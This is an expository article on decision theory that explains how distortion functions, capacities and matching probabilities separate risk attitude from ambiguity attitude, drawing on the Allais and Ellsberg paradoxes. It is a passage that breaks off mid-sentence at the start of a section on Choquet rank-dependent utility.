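# Separating Risk Attitude from Ambiguity Attitude in Savage-Style Decision Models: The Role of Distortion Functions

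## Background: acts, unknown probabilities and weighted events

Decision theory under uncertainty studies how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know what an option will bring. A person who takes a sure 40 dollars over a fair coin toss for 100 shows an attitude to risk, which here means uncertainty about events with known probabilities. A person who will bet on the coin but refuses the same bet on an unfamiliar stock index may be showing an attitude to ambiguity, which means uncertainty about events with unknown probabilities. The refusal is hard to interpret because the person may also think the index is likely to fall, or may dislike gambles of any kind.

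Economists and psychologists have spent about forty years building models that separate risk attitude from ambiguity attitude. Many of these models rely on a distortion function, or probability weighting function, which is an increasing function from [0,1] to [0,1] that fixes 0 and 1 and converts each probability in between into a weight. Someone whose function maps 0.5 to 0.4 gives an even chance of a prize the weight that an expected-utility maximiser would give a 40 per cent chance.

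The models mostly start from the framework of the American statistician Leonard Savage, and from two sets of choices that do not fit it.

### Savage's framework

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) builds its theory from states of the world, events and acts. A state of the world is a full description of how things might turn out. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which a given candidate wins an election. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state. A bet on the candidate is an act, and so is buying a house whose value depends on who wins.

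Nothing in this description mentions probability. Savage's achievement was to get probabilities out of preferences between acts. If a person's preferences obey a short list of axioms, there is a utility function u over outcomes and a single probability measure P over events such that the person ranks acts by subjective expected utility. For an act f that pays x₁ on event E₁, x₂ on E₂ and so on up to Eₙ, that is

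V(f) = P(E₁)u(x₁) + P(E₂)u(x₂) + … + P(Eₙ)u(xₙ).

Each person's preferences determine a unique measure P, but two people who both obey the axioms can have quite different ones. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, describe the theorem as combining two earlier results, Bruno de Finetti's account of subjective probability and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's derivation of expected utility for known probabilities.

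If someone is indifferent between winning a prize when E happens and winning the same prize when E does not, we can infer that P(E) = 0.5 only if that person assigns probabilities to events. Someone who considers only the worst possible outcome would also be indifferent, since both bets can pay nothing. Ruling out such cases requires a whole pattern of choices, which the axioms specify.

Two of them are the most important. One requires that a person's choice of which event to stake a prize on not depend on the size of the prize. The other is the sure-thing principle. The chapter that introduces it, reprinted as Savage (2012), *The sure-thing principle*, opens with a businessman who is considering buying a property and believes that the next presidential election bears on the purchase. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win,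 so he should buy now even though he doesn't know who will win.

The formal axiom differs slightly from the story. If two acts pay the same as each other on some event, whatever they pay elsewhere, the preference between them must not change when that common payment is replaced by another. Expected utility has this property because the shared event adds the same term to both sums, and the term cancels. The French economist Maurice Allais and the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg both challenged this axiom, in different ways.

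### Allais: the probabilities are there, but people do not average with them

Allais published his challenge in 1953, a year after putting choices of this kind to Savage at a conference in Paris. The version below uses the payoffs and probabilities from Wakker (2006), in *Uncertainty*, with a lottery of 100 equally likely tickets so that every option is an act in Savage's sense. Payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

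| Act | Tickets 1–6 | Tickets 7–13 | Tickets 14–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| B | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| D | 75 | 0 | 25 |

People commonly prefer B to A because both are unlikely to pay and B's prize is three times as large. They also commonly prefer C to D, because C pays 25,000 dollars for certain and D has a 7 per cent chance of paying nothing. But C and D differ from A and B only in that tickets 14 to 100 pay 25,000 dollars instead of 0. By the sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers B to A should therefore prefer D to C.

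With u(0) = 0, the preference for B over A requires 0.06u(75) > 0.13u(25). The preference for C over D requires u(25) > 0.06u(75) + 0.87u(25), or equivalently 0.13u(25) > 0.06u(75). No utility function satisfies both, however strongly it curves. Replacing the stated probabilities 0.06, 0.07 and 0.87 with any subjective probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ doesn't help, because the two preferences would still require p₁u(75) to be both larger and smaller than (p₁ + p₂)u(25).

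The Allais pattern can therefore appear even where nobody knows the odds. Wakker reports an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave 156 money managers the same payoffs, but replaced the tickets with three ranges for the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the pair corresponding to A and B, 77 per cent took the risky act, and in the pair corresponding to C and D, 68 per cent took the safe one. At least 45 per cent must therefore have made both choices, a combination that expected utility forbids. So people who depart from expected utility when probabilities are unknown are not necessarily reacting to ambiguity, because they might depart from it in the same way when probabilities are known.

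The Allais choices don't challenge the idea that people have probabilities. In the ticket version everyone agrees on the odds, and the problem is how people use them. A person is probabilistically sophisticated if he or she ranks acts only by the outcome distributions they have under a single probability measure. The Allais choices are consistent with this property. Ranking acts by expected utility satisfies it, and so does comparing portfolios by mean and variance. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, explain that one obtains the property from Savage's axioms by dropping the sure-thing principle and strengthening the axiom about where to stake a prize.

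### Ellsberg: no probabilities fit

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, challenged the assumption that people act as if they assign probabilities to events. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and the acts pay as follows, in dollars.

| Act | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
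|---|---|---|---|
| I: bet on red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II: bet on black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III: bet on red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV: bet on black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The most common answers are I over II and IV over III. As with Allais, the two pairs differ only in a shared column, yellow, so the switch violates the sure-thing principle. Here, the answers are also inconsistent with any assignment of probabilities to the colours. Let u(100) = 1 and u(0) = 0, and write r, b and y for the probabilities of the three colours. Preferring I to II requires r > b, but preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, which means b > r.

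The contradiction remains even without expected utility. Suppose the person forms probabilities and then transforms them with an increasing distortion function g. The preference for I over II then implies g(r) > g(b), and so r > b, because g is increasing. The other preference still implies b > r. All four acts have the same two payoffs, so a probabilistically sophisticated person who likes winning must rank them by the probability of winning, and no assignment of probabilities produces the observed ranking.

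The usual explanation is that people prefer acts with known chances of winning. The chance is exactly ⅓ for act I and ⅔ for act IV, but it could be anything from 0 to ⅔ for act II and from ⅓ to 1 for act III. Ellsberg used the word ambiguity for a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and consistency. In the work that grew out of his paper, the word has come to mean, more simply, that the probabilities are unknown.

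Older rules for choosing under ignorance do not explain the pattern. One rule picks the act whose worst payoff is highest, and another takes a weighted average of each act's best and worst payoffs. All four acts have a worst payoff of 0 and a best payoff of 100, so both rules imply indifference among them. Carelessness alone does not explain the choices either. Ellsberg tried the problem on leading theorists, and some of them, including Savage when Ellsberg last tested him, kept to their answers after seeing exactly which axiom they had broken.

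Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who felt drawn to the typical answers but thought them mistaken, compared two plans that depend on a coin toss. The first takes act I on heads and act IV on tails. The second takes act II on heads and act III on tails. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences prefers I to II and IV to III, so they like the first plan's act better whichever way the coin lands, and presumably prefer the first plan. Yet under either plan, the chance of winning 100 dollars is exactly one half whatever colour is drawn from the urn. The argument depends on the step from "better on heads and better on tails" to "better before the toss". This is the same reasoning the businessman used about the election, and someone who has just rejected the sure-thing principle for the urn has little reason to accept it for the coin. Still, Raiffa's argument shows that these preferences have a more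 concrete drawback than violating an abstract axiom.

People also sometimes prefer ambiguity. Ellsberg noted a smaller group with the reverse preferences, II over I and III over IV. In later work he imagined two urns of 100 balls in ten colours, one with ten of each and the other with an unknown mix. He expected most people to choose the known urn for a bet that wins on nine of the ten colours, but thought a significant number would choose the unknown urn for a bet that wins on just one, since the chance there might be a good deal better than 10 per cent. Machina and Siniscalchi cite several experiments that found this kind of reversal. A model of ambiguity must therefore allow for people who avoid it in one range of likelihoods and seek it in another.

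### Capacities and the Choquet integral

If no probability fits the urn, one option is to still assign numbers to events but drop the rule that they add. A capacity assigns each event a number between 0 and 1, with 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one, and never assigns an event a smaller number than any event it contains. A probability is a capacity for which the number assigned to a union of two disjoint events is the sum of their numbers.

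Let W denote the capacity that governs a person's choices, or the event weight for short. For Ellsberg's urn, the weights might be W(red) = ⅓, W(black) = W(yellow) = 0.2, W(black or yellow) = ⅔ and W(red or yellow) = 0.53. These values produce both typical preferences. They are not additive, since black and yellow have weights of 0.2 each but a joint weight of ⅔, because only their combined proportion is known.

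Valuing an act with more than two outcomes is less straightforward, because multiplying each utility by the weight of its event and adding, as in expected utility, can give a better act a lower value. If utility is linear in money, a bet paying 100 on black or yellow is worth about 66.7. Raising the payment on black to 101 gives the act three distinct outcomes and a value of 0.2 × 101 + 0.2 × 100 = 40.2. The value falls by more than a third, even though the new act is never worse and sometimes better. The 1979 version of prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's model of choice under risk, had a fault of this type, which they removed in 1992 by adopting the solution that follows.

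The solution is to weight outcomes cumulatively, from the best down. Order them so that x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₙ. The weight of the best outcome is W(E₁). The weight of the next is whatever E₂ adds to the capacity when it joins E₁, which is W(E₁∪E₂) − W(E₁), and so on:

πⱼ = W(E₁∪…∪Eⱼ) − W(E₁∪…∪Eⱼ₋₁).

These decision weights sum to 1. The sum of πⱼu(xⱼ) is called the Choquet integral of the act's utility, after the French mathematician Gustave Choquet.

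Suppose an act pays 100 on E₁, 50 on E₂ and 0 on E₃, with W(E₁) = 0.2 and W(E₁∪E₂) = 0.6, and let utility be linear. The decision weights are 0.2 for E₁, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for E₂ and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for E₃. The act's value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 40.

We can get the same number by dividing the act's payoff into amounts of money. The act pays the first 50 dollars if E₁ or E₂ happens, which has weight 0.6, so they contribute 30. It pays the next 50 only if E₁ happens, which has weight 0.2, so they contribute 10. The general formula does the same with levels of utility. For an act f with non-negative utilities, it integrates W(u(f) > t), the weight of the event that utility exceeds t, over all t from 0 upwards.

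An event's decision weight thus depends on its rank. Suppose W(E₂) is 0.3 and the prizes are swapped, so that E₂ pays 100 and E₁ pays 50. E₂ now ranks first and gets a weight of 0.3, E₁ gets 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the act is worth 45. E₂ had a weight of 0.4 in the original act, even though the person's view of E₂ is the same in both cases.

So long as the ranking of states stays the same, though, the weights stay the same too, and the values of acts add as they do under ordinary averaging. Two acts are comonotonic if they never rank two states in opposite order, so that neither hedges the other. Suppose we add to the original act a second one that pays 30 on E₁, 20 on E₂ and 0 on E₃. The second act is worth 14, and the combined act, which pays 130, 70 and 0, is worth 54, exactly 40 + 14. The values no longer add if the second act pays only on E₃. If W(E₃) = 0.2 and W(E₁∪E₃) = 0.5, a payment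 of 100 on E₃ is worth 20 by itself, but adding it to the original act gives 100 on E₁ or E₃ and 50 on E₂. This is worth 75, which is 15 more than the sum of the separate values because the payment on E₃ hedges the original act. David Schmeidler, who brought capacities into decision theory, proved in 1986 that additivity for comonotonic acts comes close to defining the Choquet integral. Van Oosten and Wang (2025) state in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* that any way of valuing acts is a Choquet integral for some capacity if it has this property, never values a better-paying act lower and gives a sure 1 the value 1.

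### Two repairs

The economist John Quiggin reached the same ranking device in 1982 from the side of known probabilities. In his rank-dependent utility an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on its rank among the outcomes. With outcomes again in order from the best down, the weight of the outcome xⱼ is

πⱼ = g(p₁ + … + pⱼ) − g(p₁ + … + pⱼ₋₁),

where g is the risk distortion, the distortion function a person applies to known probabilities. This is the Choquet integral with W(E) = g(P(E)). If g is the identity, the weights are the probabilities themselves and expected utility returns.

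A risk distortion g can produce the Allais choices even when utility is linear. Suppose utility equals the prize in thousands of dollars, with g(0.06) = 0.10, g(0.13) = 0.16 and g(0.93) = 0.78. Act A is worth 0.16 × 25 = 4 and act B is worth 0.10 × 75 = 7.5, so B is preferred to A. Act C is worth 25 and act D is worth 0.10 × 75 + (0.78 − 0.10) × 25 = 24.5, so C is preferred to D. This pattern arises because g gives tickets 7 to 13 different weights in the two choices. Their weight is 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 when they raise the chance of a prize from 6 to 13 per cent, but 1 − 0.78 = 0.22 when they raise it from 93 per cent to certainty.

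More generally, the Allais choices require g to be steeper near 1 than in the middle. A convex g can meet this condition. It gives an outcome more weight the worse its rank, which one can read as pessimism. Wakker reports that most measured distortions instead have an inverse-S shape, which overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones. This shape is also steep near 1, and it also explains why people who insure their houses buy lottery tickets.

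Rank-dependent utility cannot explain the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn problem because it starts from probabilities. A person who follows the model is probabilistically sophisticated whatever the shape of the distortion function g.

Schmeidler's own model, Choquet expected utility, was published in 1989 after circulating since 1982, and it can explain the Ellsberg choices. It averages utilities with a capacity instead of a probability, and it requires no underlying probability. With the event weights above and linear utility, Ellsberg's acts I to IV are worth about 33, 20, 53 and 67, which matches the order people report. The model can't explain the Allais choices in its usual reading, where the capacity agrees with the known probabilities wherever there are any. For example, W(red) is ⅓ because 30 of the 90 balls are red. For the lottery tickets the capacity is then an ordinary probability,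 so each decision weight πⱼ reduces to pⱼ and the person maximises expected utility, which again rules out choosing both B over A and C over D.

The restriction comes partly from Schmeidler's setting, where the outcomes of acts are lotteries and people are assumed to value those lotteries by expected utility. Wakker thinks later studies kept it mainly for simplicity, and regards it as unrealistic. Van Oosten and Wang point out that the other prominent models of ambiguity also reduce to expected utility when there is no ambiguity. One of these is maxmin expected utility, in which a person considers a set of probability measures and judges each act by the least favourable one.

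The same person can choose C over D with lottery tickets and red over black with the urn. A Choquet integral can describe this person if W departs from the known probabilities as well as from additivity. Choquet rank-dependent utility does this in a structured way, by applying a risk distortion to a second capacity. But W alone doesn't separate risk attitude from ambiguity attitude. If the event weight of black is 0.2, some of the gap between 0.2 and ⅓ may come from how this person treats any one-in-three chance, and the rest from not knowing how many black balls there are. A model that separates the two attitudes needs a way to divide that gap.

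## How bets with known probabilities separate the two attitudes

An urn holds black and red balls in an unknown proportion, and a person would pay 25 dollars for a bet that wins 100 dollars on black, and 25 dollars for the same bet on red. If utility is linear in money, each colour has an event weight of ¼. Bets on the urn alone cannot distinguish between two kinds of people who fit this description, but a fair coin toss with the same prize can. One considers the colours equally likely but squares every probability, so that ½ becomes ¼, and would pay only 25 dollars for the coin toss. The other takes known probabilities at face value and would pay 50 dollars for it, but lowers each colour's weight to ¼ because the mixture is unknown.

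### Why choices over acts can leave the split open

In Choquet rank-dependent utility the event weight is W = g∘ν, a risk distortion g applied to a second capacity ν. Let h be any strictly increasing distortion function that takes every value from 0 to 1, so that it has an inverse h⁻¹. Applying h⁻¹ and then h changes nothing, and therefore

W = g∘ν = (g∘h)∘(h⁻¹∘ν).

The function g∘h is again a distortion function and h⁻¹∘ν is again a capacity, so the new pair is a model of the same kind. It gives each event the same weight as the original pair and ranks all acts in the same order. In the urn example, the person who takes known probabilities at face value has g(p) = p and ν(black) = ¼. If h(p) = p², then g∘h squares probabilities and the new capacity of black is h⁻¹(¼) = ½, which describes the other person. A complete record of someone's choices determines W, and determines utility up to the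 choice of zero and unit, but it does not determine how W divides into g and ν unless something fixes one of them independently.

Ambiguity attitude can also pass for curvature of the utility function. Van Oosten and Wang illustrate this with multiplier preferences, which the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001 for decision makers who have a best estimate of the probabilities but fear that it is wrong. The person has a reference probability Q and values an act X, which pays money, at

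V(X) = min over μ of [E_μ(X) + βH(μ|Q)].

Here μ ranges over all probability measures, and E_μ(X) is the expected payoff under μ. H(μ|Q) is the relative entropy, the average of log(dμ/dQ) under μ, which is 0 when μ equals Q and grows as μ departs from it. The person looks for the probabilities that make the act look worst, but adds a penalty for departing from Q. A larger β increases this penalty and so keeps the chosen probabilities closer to Q. Payoffs enter as plain amounts of money, so this person is risk-neutral.

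With finitely many states, the minimising measure gives state i a probability proportional to qᵢexp(−xᵢ/β), where qᵢ is the state's probability under Q and xᵢ is the payoff there. This moves probability towards the states that pay badly. Substituting it back gives

V(X) = −β log E_Q[exp(−X/β)].

V(X) increases with E_Q[−exp(−X/β)], so the two rank all acts in the same order. But E_Q[−exp(−X/β)] is the expected utility of someone who trusts Q completely and has the utility function −exp(−x/β).

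Suppose Q gives black a probability of ½, the prize is 100 dollars and β is 50. The risk-neutral person who doubts Q evaluates the bet as if black had a probability of about 0.119. The expected payoff is then 11.92 dollars and the penalty is 16.39, so the bet is worth 28.31 dollars. The person who trusts Q computes an expected utility of about −0.568, which is also the utility of 28.31 dollars for certain. The two also value every other act equally, although β measures the doubter's ambiguity aversion and the other person's risk aversion. A fair coin toss for 100 dollars would separate them, since the doubter would pay 50 dollars for it and the other person would still pay 28.31.

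### The dispute over what counts as neutral

Ambiguity aversion must be defined relative to a neutral standard. Two definitions from the late 1990s use different standards, but both follow the method used to define risk aversion. That method first defines when one person is more risk averse than another, then treats people who rank acts by expected value as risk neutral, and finally calls a person risk averse if they are more risk averse than some risk-neutral person.

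Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, treats every probabilistically sophisticated preference as neutral to ambiguity. A person with such a preference turns each act into a lottery, and how they evaluate that lottery reflects only their attitude to risk. Ellsberg's typical choices therefore count as a departure from ambiguity neutrality, but Allais's do not. It follows that, for Choquet preferences under mild regularity conditions, replacing every event weight W(E) with φ(W(E)) never changes whether the person counts as ambiguity averse, where φ is any strictly increasing distortion that takes every value from 0 to 1. The transformation applies equally to events with known and unknown probabilities, so it changes only the risk distortion.

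The benchmark in Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), *Ambiguity Made Precise*, is narrower and admits only subjective expected utility. They want a definition that applies to any decision problem, including one with no coins or lotteries, and they hold that the only acts everyone would agree to call unambiguous are those that pay the same in every state. Under their definition, a person with Choquet preferences is ambiguity averse exactly when the core of W is not empty, meaning that some probability measure gives every event at least the weight W gives it. A convex distortion g of a single probability P meets this condition, because g(p) is never above p and P therefore lies in the core. So the definition can classify someone who is only pessimistic about known odds as ambiguity averse.

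Ghirardato and Marinacci accept this drawback and suggest "chance aversion" as an alternative name for what they measure. They defend their approach partly on normative grounds, since they think missing information is a good reason to depart from expected utility and find the other documented reasons less compelling. They also point to the person who gives black and red a weight of ¼ each. Under Epstein's benchmark, this person counts as neutral to ambiguity, because a probability of ½ for each colour and a suitable distortion reproduce the weights. Yet the person knows nothing about the mixture, and it would be odd to rule out in advance that this ignorance contributes to the low bids.

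Another of their examples is harder to dismiss. One urn holds 100 balls with at least 40 of each of two colours, and a second holds 100 with at least 10 of each. A person gives each colour in the first urn a weight of 0.4 and each colour in the second a weight of 0.1. No probability fits this ranking, since the probabilities of the two colours in each urn would have to sum to 1. But if constant acts are the only unambiguous ones, the person still counts as neutral under the wide benchmark. Epstein defines neutrality as being both ambiguity averse and ambiguity loving. This person is averse because some extremely optimistic probabilistically sophisticated person values every act more highly, and loving because some extremely pessimistic one values every act less.

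The objection on the other side is about the Allais tickets. Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, note that the narrow benchmark would classify some sets of ticket numbers as ambiguous for a person who makes the Allais choices, even if that person accepts that the tickets are equally likely. The two standards can even give opposite verdicts. Epstein considers Ellsberg's three-colour urn with these weights:

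| Event | Weight |
|---|---|
| Red (30 of 90 balls) | 1/12 |
| Black | 1/6 |
| Yellow | 1/6 |
| Black or yellow (60 of 90 balls) | 1/3 |
| Red or black | 1/2 |
| Red or yellow | 1/2 |

This person would rather bet on black than on red, and on red or yellow than on black or yellow, which reverses the usual pattern and looks like a taste for ambiguity. Yet if each colour has probability ⅓, every single colour and every pair has a probability above its weight, so the core is not empty and the narrow benchmark classifies the person as ambiguity averse. Ghirardato and Marinacci reply that the weights of red and its complement add up to only 5/12, so this person evidently does not treat red as unambiguous. That is consistent, but it requires that someone who has been told the number of red balls finds red ambiguous. It seems more natural to say that the person is very pessimistic about all odds,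 with g(⅓) = 1/12 and g(⅔) = ⅓, and likes ambiguity.

Van Oosten and Wang give an example that counts against the wide benchmark. A person considers every measure μ whose relative entropy H(μ|Q) is at most ε, and values each act by its lowest expected utility over these measures. Relative entropy does not distinguish between events with the same probability under Q, so the value of an act depends only on its outcome distribution under Q. The person is therefore probabilistically sophisticated, and so neutral to ambiguity by the wide benchmark. But this is a case of maxmin expected utility, the textbook model of disliking ambiguity. With ε at about 0.02, an event with probability ½ under Q has a lowest probability of 0.4, so with linear utility this person would pay 40 dollars for a 100-dollar bet on either colour of the urn. The coin has known odds, so the same person would pay 50 dollars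 for a 100-dollar bet on the coin toss, and therefore prefers the coin to either colour, as Ellsberg described.

The wide benchmark goes wrong here because it relies on the assumption, which Epstein and Zhang acknowledge, that someone who uses a subjective probability to turn acts into lotteries evaluates those lotteries just as they would evaluate lotteries with stated odds. Van Oosten and Wang conclude that neutrality requires this as a separate condition. Checking it requires acts with stated odds. Epstein's theorem supports this, because it shows that neutral people are probabilistically sophisticated only when the family of unambiguous events is rich. Ghirardato and Marinacci agree that the wide benchmark gives sensible answers in that case. But they object that many problems of interest, including Ellsberg's urn, lack such a family, and that a measure of ambiguity attitude should not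 depend on an outsider's opinion about which events are ambiguous.

### Assuming expected utility, or deriving the known events

The oldest way around the problem is to assume a form for g. In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed a framework in which each state of the world leads to a lottery with known odds instead of a final outcome, as if a horse race decided which roulette wheel the person gets to play. If people value the lotteries by expected utility, g is the identity, W equals ν, and any failure of the weights to add up is due to ambiguity.

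In this setting, the penalty parameter θ in the multiplier example can no longer be read as ordinary risk aversion. Strzalecki (2011) shows in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that the person evaluates a pure lottery by its expected utility u, but evaluates an act whose payoff depends on the state by the average of −exp(−u/θ) under the reference probability. So u governs choices among lotteries, and θ affects only acts that involve the state. With linear u and θ = 50, a bet on the known urn is worth 50 dollars and a bet on the unknown urn is worth 28.31 dollars.

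When people distort known probabilities, as in the Allais choices, an analyst who has ruled out such distortion must attribute its effect to curved utility or to ambiguity. Epstein and Zhang add that the framework is awkward for describing behaviour when an observer sees only Savage-style acts.

A person's preferences can reveal which events are unambiguous. To test an event T, we compare two acts using disjoint events A and B outside T. One act pays the better of two prizes on A and the worse on B, the other does the reverse, and both pay the same everywhere else. T is unambiguous if changing the common payoff on T never reverses the preference between any two such acts, and the same holds for T's complement. In Ellsberg's urn, people who prefer betting on red to betting on black switch to black when the common payoff on yellow rises from 0 to 100 dollars, so yellow is ambiguous.

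Given this definition and six axioms, Epstein and Zhang prove that there is a unique probability measure on the unambiguous events, and that the person ranks acts depending only on those events (unambiguous acts) by their outcome distributions alone. Preferences therefore determine both which events have probabilities and what those probabilities are. Risk attitude is how the person ranks unambiguous acts, and ambiguity attitude is how the person ranks those acts against all others. Unusually, two events can have known probabilities even if their overlap does not. In an urn of 100 red, black, green and white balls, where red and black together make 50 and so do green and black, each of those pairs has a known probability, but black does not.

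The method has trouble with simple cases. If the urn holds only two colours, there are no other events to test either colour against, so both count as unambiguous even for someone who has no idea of the mixture. Epstein and Zhang also construct a person who faces two urns, knows the odds for only one, is probabilistically sophisticated within each, and would always rather bet on a given event in the known urn. Events in the unknown urn are classified as ambiguous when they can be compared with events outside it, but an analyst who saw only bets on that urn would classify them all as unambiguous.

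More fundamentally, Ghirardato and Marinacci doubt that any definition based on preferences alone could distinguish a person who distrusts stated odds from one who trusts them but distorts them. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 40 per cent chance and a listener bets as though the chance were 30 per cent. The listener may take known odds at face value but distrust the forecaster, which makes rain ambiguous. Or the listener may trust the forecaster but mark down every 40 per cent chance, which makes rain merely risky. There is also a technical difficulty with one of the six axioms, which requires that the person can divide unambiguous events into small enough unambiguous pieces. *Ambiguous Events and Maxmin Expected Utility* (Amarante and Filiz, 2004) shows that under maxmin expected utility this axiom is incompatible with Epstein and Zhang's notion of an unambiguous event.

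### Matching an event to a known chance

The remaining remedy is to specify the known events from the start. Van Oosten and Wang add to Savage's framework a family of events with an agreed probability measure P, such as the events generated by a trusted random number generator. The family must be rich, meaning that an event of probability p contains events of every probability below p, so that every probability between 0 and 1 is available as a known chance. The matching probability ν(E) of an event E is the known probability at which a person is indifferent between a bet that wins with that probability and a bet on E with the same prize.

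Four axioms guarantee that every event has exactly one such number:

- Risk conformity: if two acts depend only on known events and have the same outcome distribution under P, the person is indifferent between them.
- Monotonicity: an act that pays at least as much as another in every state is at least as good.
- Strict risk monotonicity: among acts that depend only on known events, one that pays at least as much with probability 1, and more with positive probability, is strictly better.
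- Continuity: if a bounded sequence of acts converges state by state, and every act in it is at least as good as some act X, then the limit is also at least as good as X. The same holds for "at most as good".

The idea of the proof is to hold the bet on E fixed and raise the known chance p from 0 to 1. By risk conformity, only p matters, not which numbers on the generator win. By monotonicity, the bet on E is at least as good as a chance of 0 and at most as good as a chance of 1. By continuity, the values of p at which the known bet is at least as good as the bet on E form a closed set, and so do the values at which it is at most as good. Together these sets cover the interval from 0 to 1, which two non-empty closed sets can do only if they share a point. At a shared point, the person is indifferent between the two bets. Strict risk monotonicity rules out a second such point, since the larger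 chance would be strictly better.

An event can have several matching probabilities or none. Someone who considers only the worst possible payoff is indifferent between all known chances of winning below 1, so many probabilities match the same event. Someone who values every gamble with known odds, however slim, at an extra 5 dollars violates continuity. For that person, a bet on an unfamiliar event worth 3 dollars has no match, because it is better than no chance of winning but worse than a one-in-a-million chance. A match may also be missing when there are too few events with known probabilities. Ellsberg's urn alone offers known chances of only ⅓ and ⅔, so a preference for red over black shows that black's matching probability is below ⅓ but not how far below.

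The four axioms imply that ν is a capacity, that it ranks events as the person does, and that it equals P on every event with a known probability. They do not involve a Choquet integral or a distortion function. If the person also follows Choquet rank-dependent utility, then ν is the inner capacity in W = g∘ν. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker proved a result of this kind in 2016, as Theorem 3.1 of a study of ambiguity attitudes, and experimenters use matching probabilities because of it.

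The proof is a cancellation. Let the prize be 100 dollars, and suppose a person is indifferent between betting on E and a known 40 per cent chance of the same prize. This person's utility is the square root of money, so u(100) = 10 and u(0) = 0, and g(0.4) = 0.3. The known bet has a value of g(0.4)u(100) = 0.3 × 10 = 3, and the bet on E has a value of g(ν(E)) × 10. Indifference means that

g(ν(E)) × 10 = g(0.4) × 10.

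The 10 cancels, which removes utility. Since g is strictly increasing, g(ν(E)) = g(0.4) implies ν(E) = 0.4, which removes g. We can therefore find ν(E) without knowing that g(0.4) is 0.3 or that utility is a square root.

A cash price would not have isolated ambiguity attitude. The person above would pay 9 dollars for the bet on E, because 9 dollars has a utility of 3. Someone with linear utility and no risk distortion, who also matches E to a 40 per cent chance, would pay 40 dollars. The second price is more than four times the first, although both people have the same attitude to the ambiguity of E.

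Events with known probabilities also rule out relabelling g and ν. The capacity h⁻¹∘ν would give an event with known probability p the value h⁻¹(p), which equals p for every p only if h is the identity. Once ν is fixed, choices among lotteries with known probabilities reveal u and g in the usual way. Suppose that in Ellsberg's urn the event weight of black is 0.2 and that of red is 0.28, and that the person matches black to a known chance of 0.25. Then g(⅓) = 0.28, g(0.25) = 0.2 and ν(black) = 0.25. The person lowers black from ⅓ to 0.25 because of ambiguity, then treats 0.25 as 0.2, as they would any known chance of that size. Matching identifies both functions, but it does not give a unique split of the total fall from ⅓ to 0.2. The part attributed to ambiguity is about 0.083 if ambiguity is taken first and 0.28 − 0.2 = 0.08 if risk is taken first.

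### What matching assumes

A matching probability reflects belief as well as attitude. If someone matches a rise in a stock index to a 40 per cent chance, this may be because the mixture of good and bad news is hard to read, or because the person expects a fall. Matching the opposite event as well helps to separate these explanations. If the match for "no rise" is 0.6, the two matches sum to 1, as they would for a person who assigns the rise an ordinary probability of 0.4. If it is also 0.4, the sum falls short of 1 by 0.2, which no probability for the rise can account for. Experimenters build indexes of ambiguity attitude from sums like this. Ghirardato and Marinacci describe essentially the same test for their two-colour urn, and say that with a suitable randomising device it would show whether low bids on both colours come from risk or from ambiguity.

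The person also has to believe the stated odds. A participant who suspects that the experimenter has tampered with the generator may not fully trust an announced 40 per cent chance, and will ask for a higher announced chance before giving up a bet on E. The measured ν(E) is then too high, and the method understates ambiguity aversion. Outside the laboratory, the modeller often decides which events count as known, and that choice can determine the result. Epstein observes that every preference for a sure payment over a gamble has to be attributed to ambiguity if constant acts are the only unambiguous ones, and to risk if all events are unambiguous. He considers it a limitation of his own definition that the unambiguous events must be specified from outside.

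Utility cancels only if the person values money won on the unknown event the same way as money won on the known one. Strzalecki's version of multiplier preferences violates this because it applies the extra function −exp(−u/θ) to acts that depend on the state but not to lotteries. With θ = 50, linear u and a reference probability of ½, the person matches a 100-dollar bet on black to a known chance of about 0.28, but a 10-dollar bet on black to about 0.48. Both matches are correct for their prizes, so there is no single ν(black), and an experimenter who uses only one prize would mistake an effect of the stakes for a fixed property of the event. Repeating the match with different prizes can detect this.

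Matches for single events also do not always determine how a person values acts with several outcomes. Ghirardato and Marinacci describe two people with maxmin preferences over three states, which could be an index falling, staying put or rising. The more confident person considers two probability distributions. One gives a fall and a rise a 50% chance each, and the other makes no change certain. The less confident person also considers a third, which gives a fall and no change a 50% chance each. Every event has the same lowest probability for both people, so all their matching probabilities agree. But for an act that pays $0 if the index falls, $50 if it stays put and $100 if it rises, the more confident person's worst expected payoff is $50 and the other's is $25. This cannot happen in a Choquet model, where the utility function and the event weights together determine the value of every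 act.

The distortion g drops out only if the person applies the same g to both bets. Imagine someone who considers black and red equally likely but treats one half as 0.45 when it comes from a coin and as 0.3 when it comes from the urn. Matching still gives a definite answer, the known chance p for which g(p) = 0.3, perhaps about 0.35. One can describe this person as having either a single distortion function and a non-additive capacity with ν(black) = ν(red) = 0.35, or ordinary probabilities of ½ and a different distortion function for the urn. Both descriptions imply the same values for the bets on black, on red and on the coin, so choosing between the descriptions requires evidence from other events or a further assumption about how people form their weights.

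## One risk distortion for every act

Choquet rank-dependent utility takes the single-distortion route. It applies the same function g to the coin, the urn and every other source of uncertainty, and puts whatever g cannot explain into a capacity ν that need not be additive. A person ranks acts by

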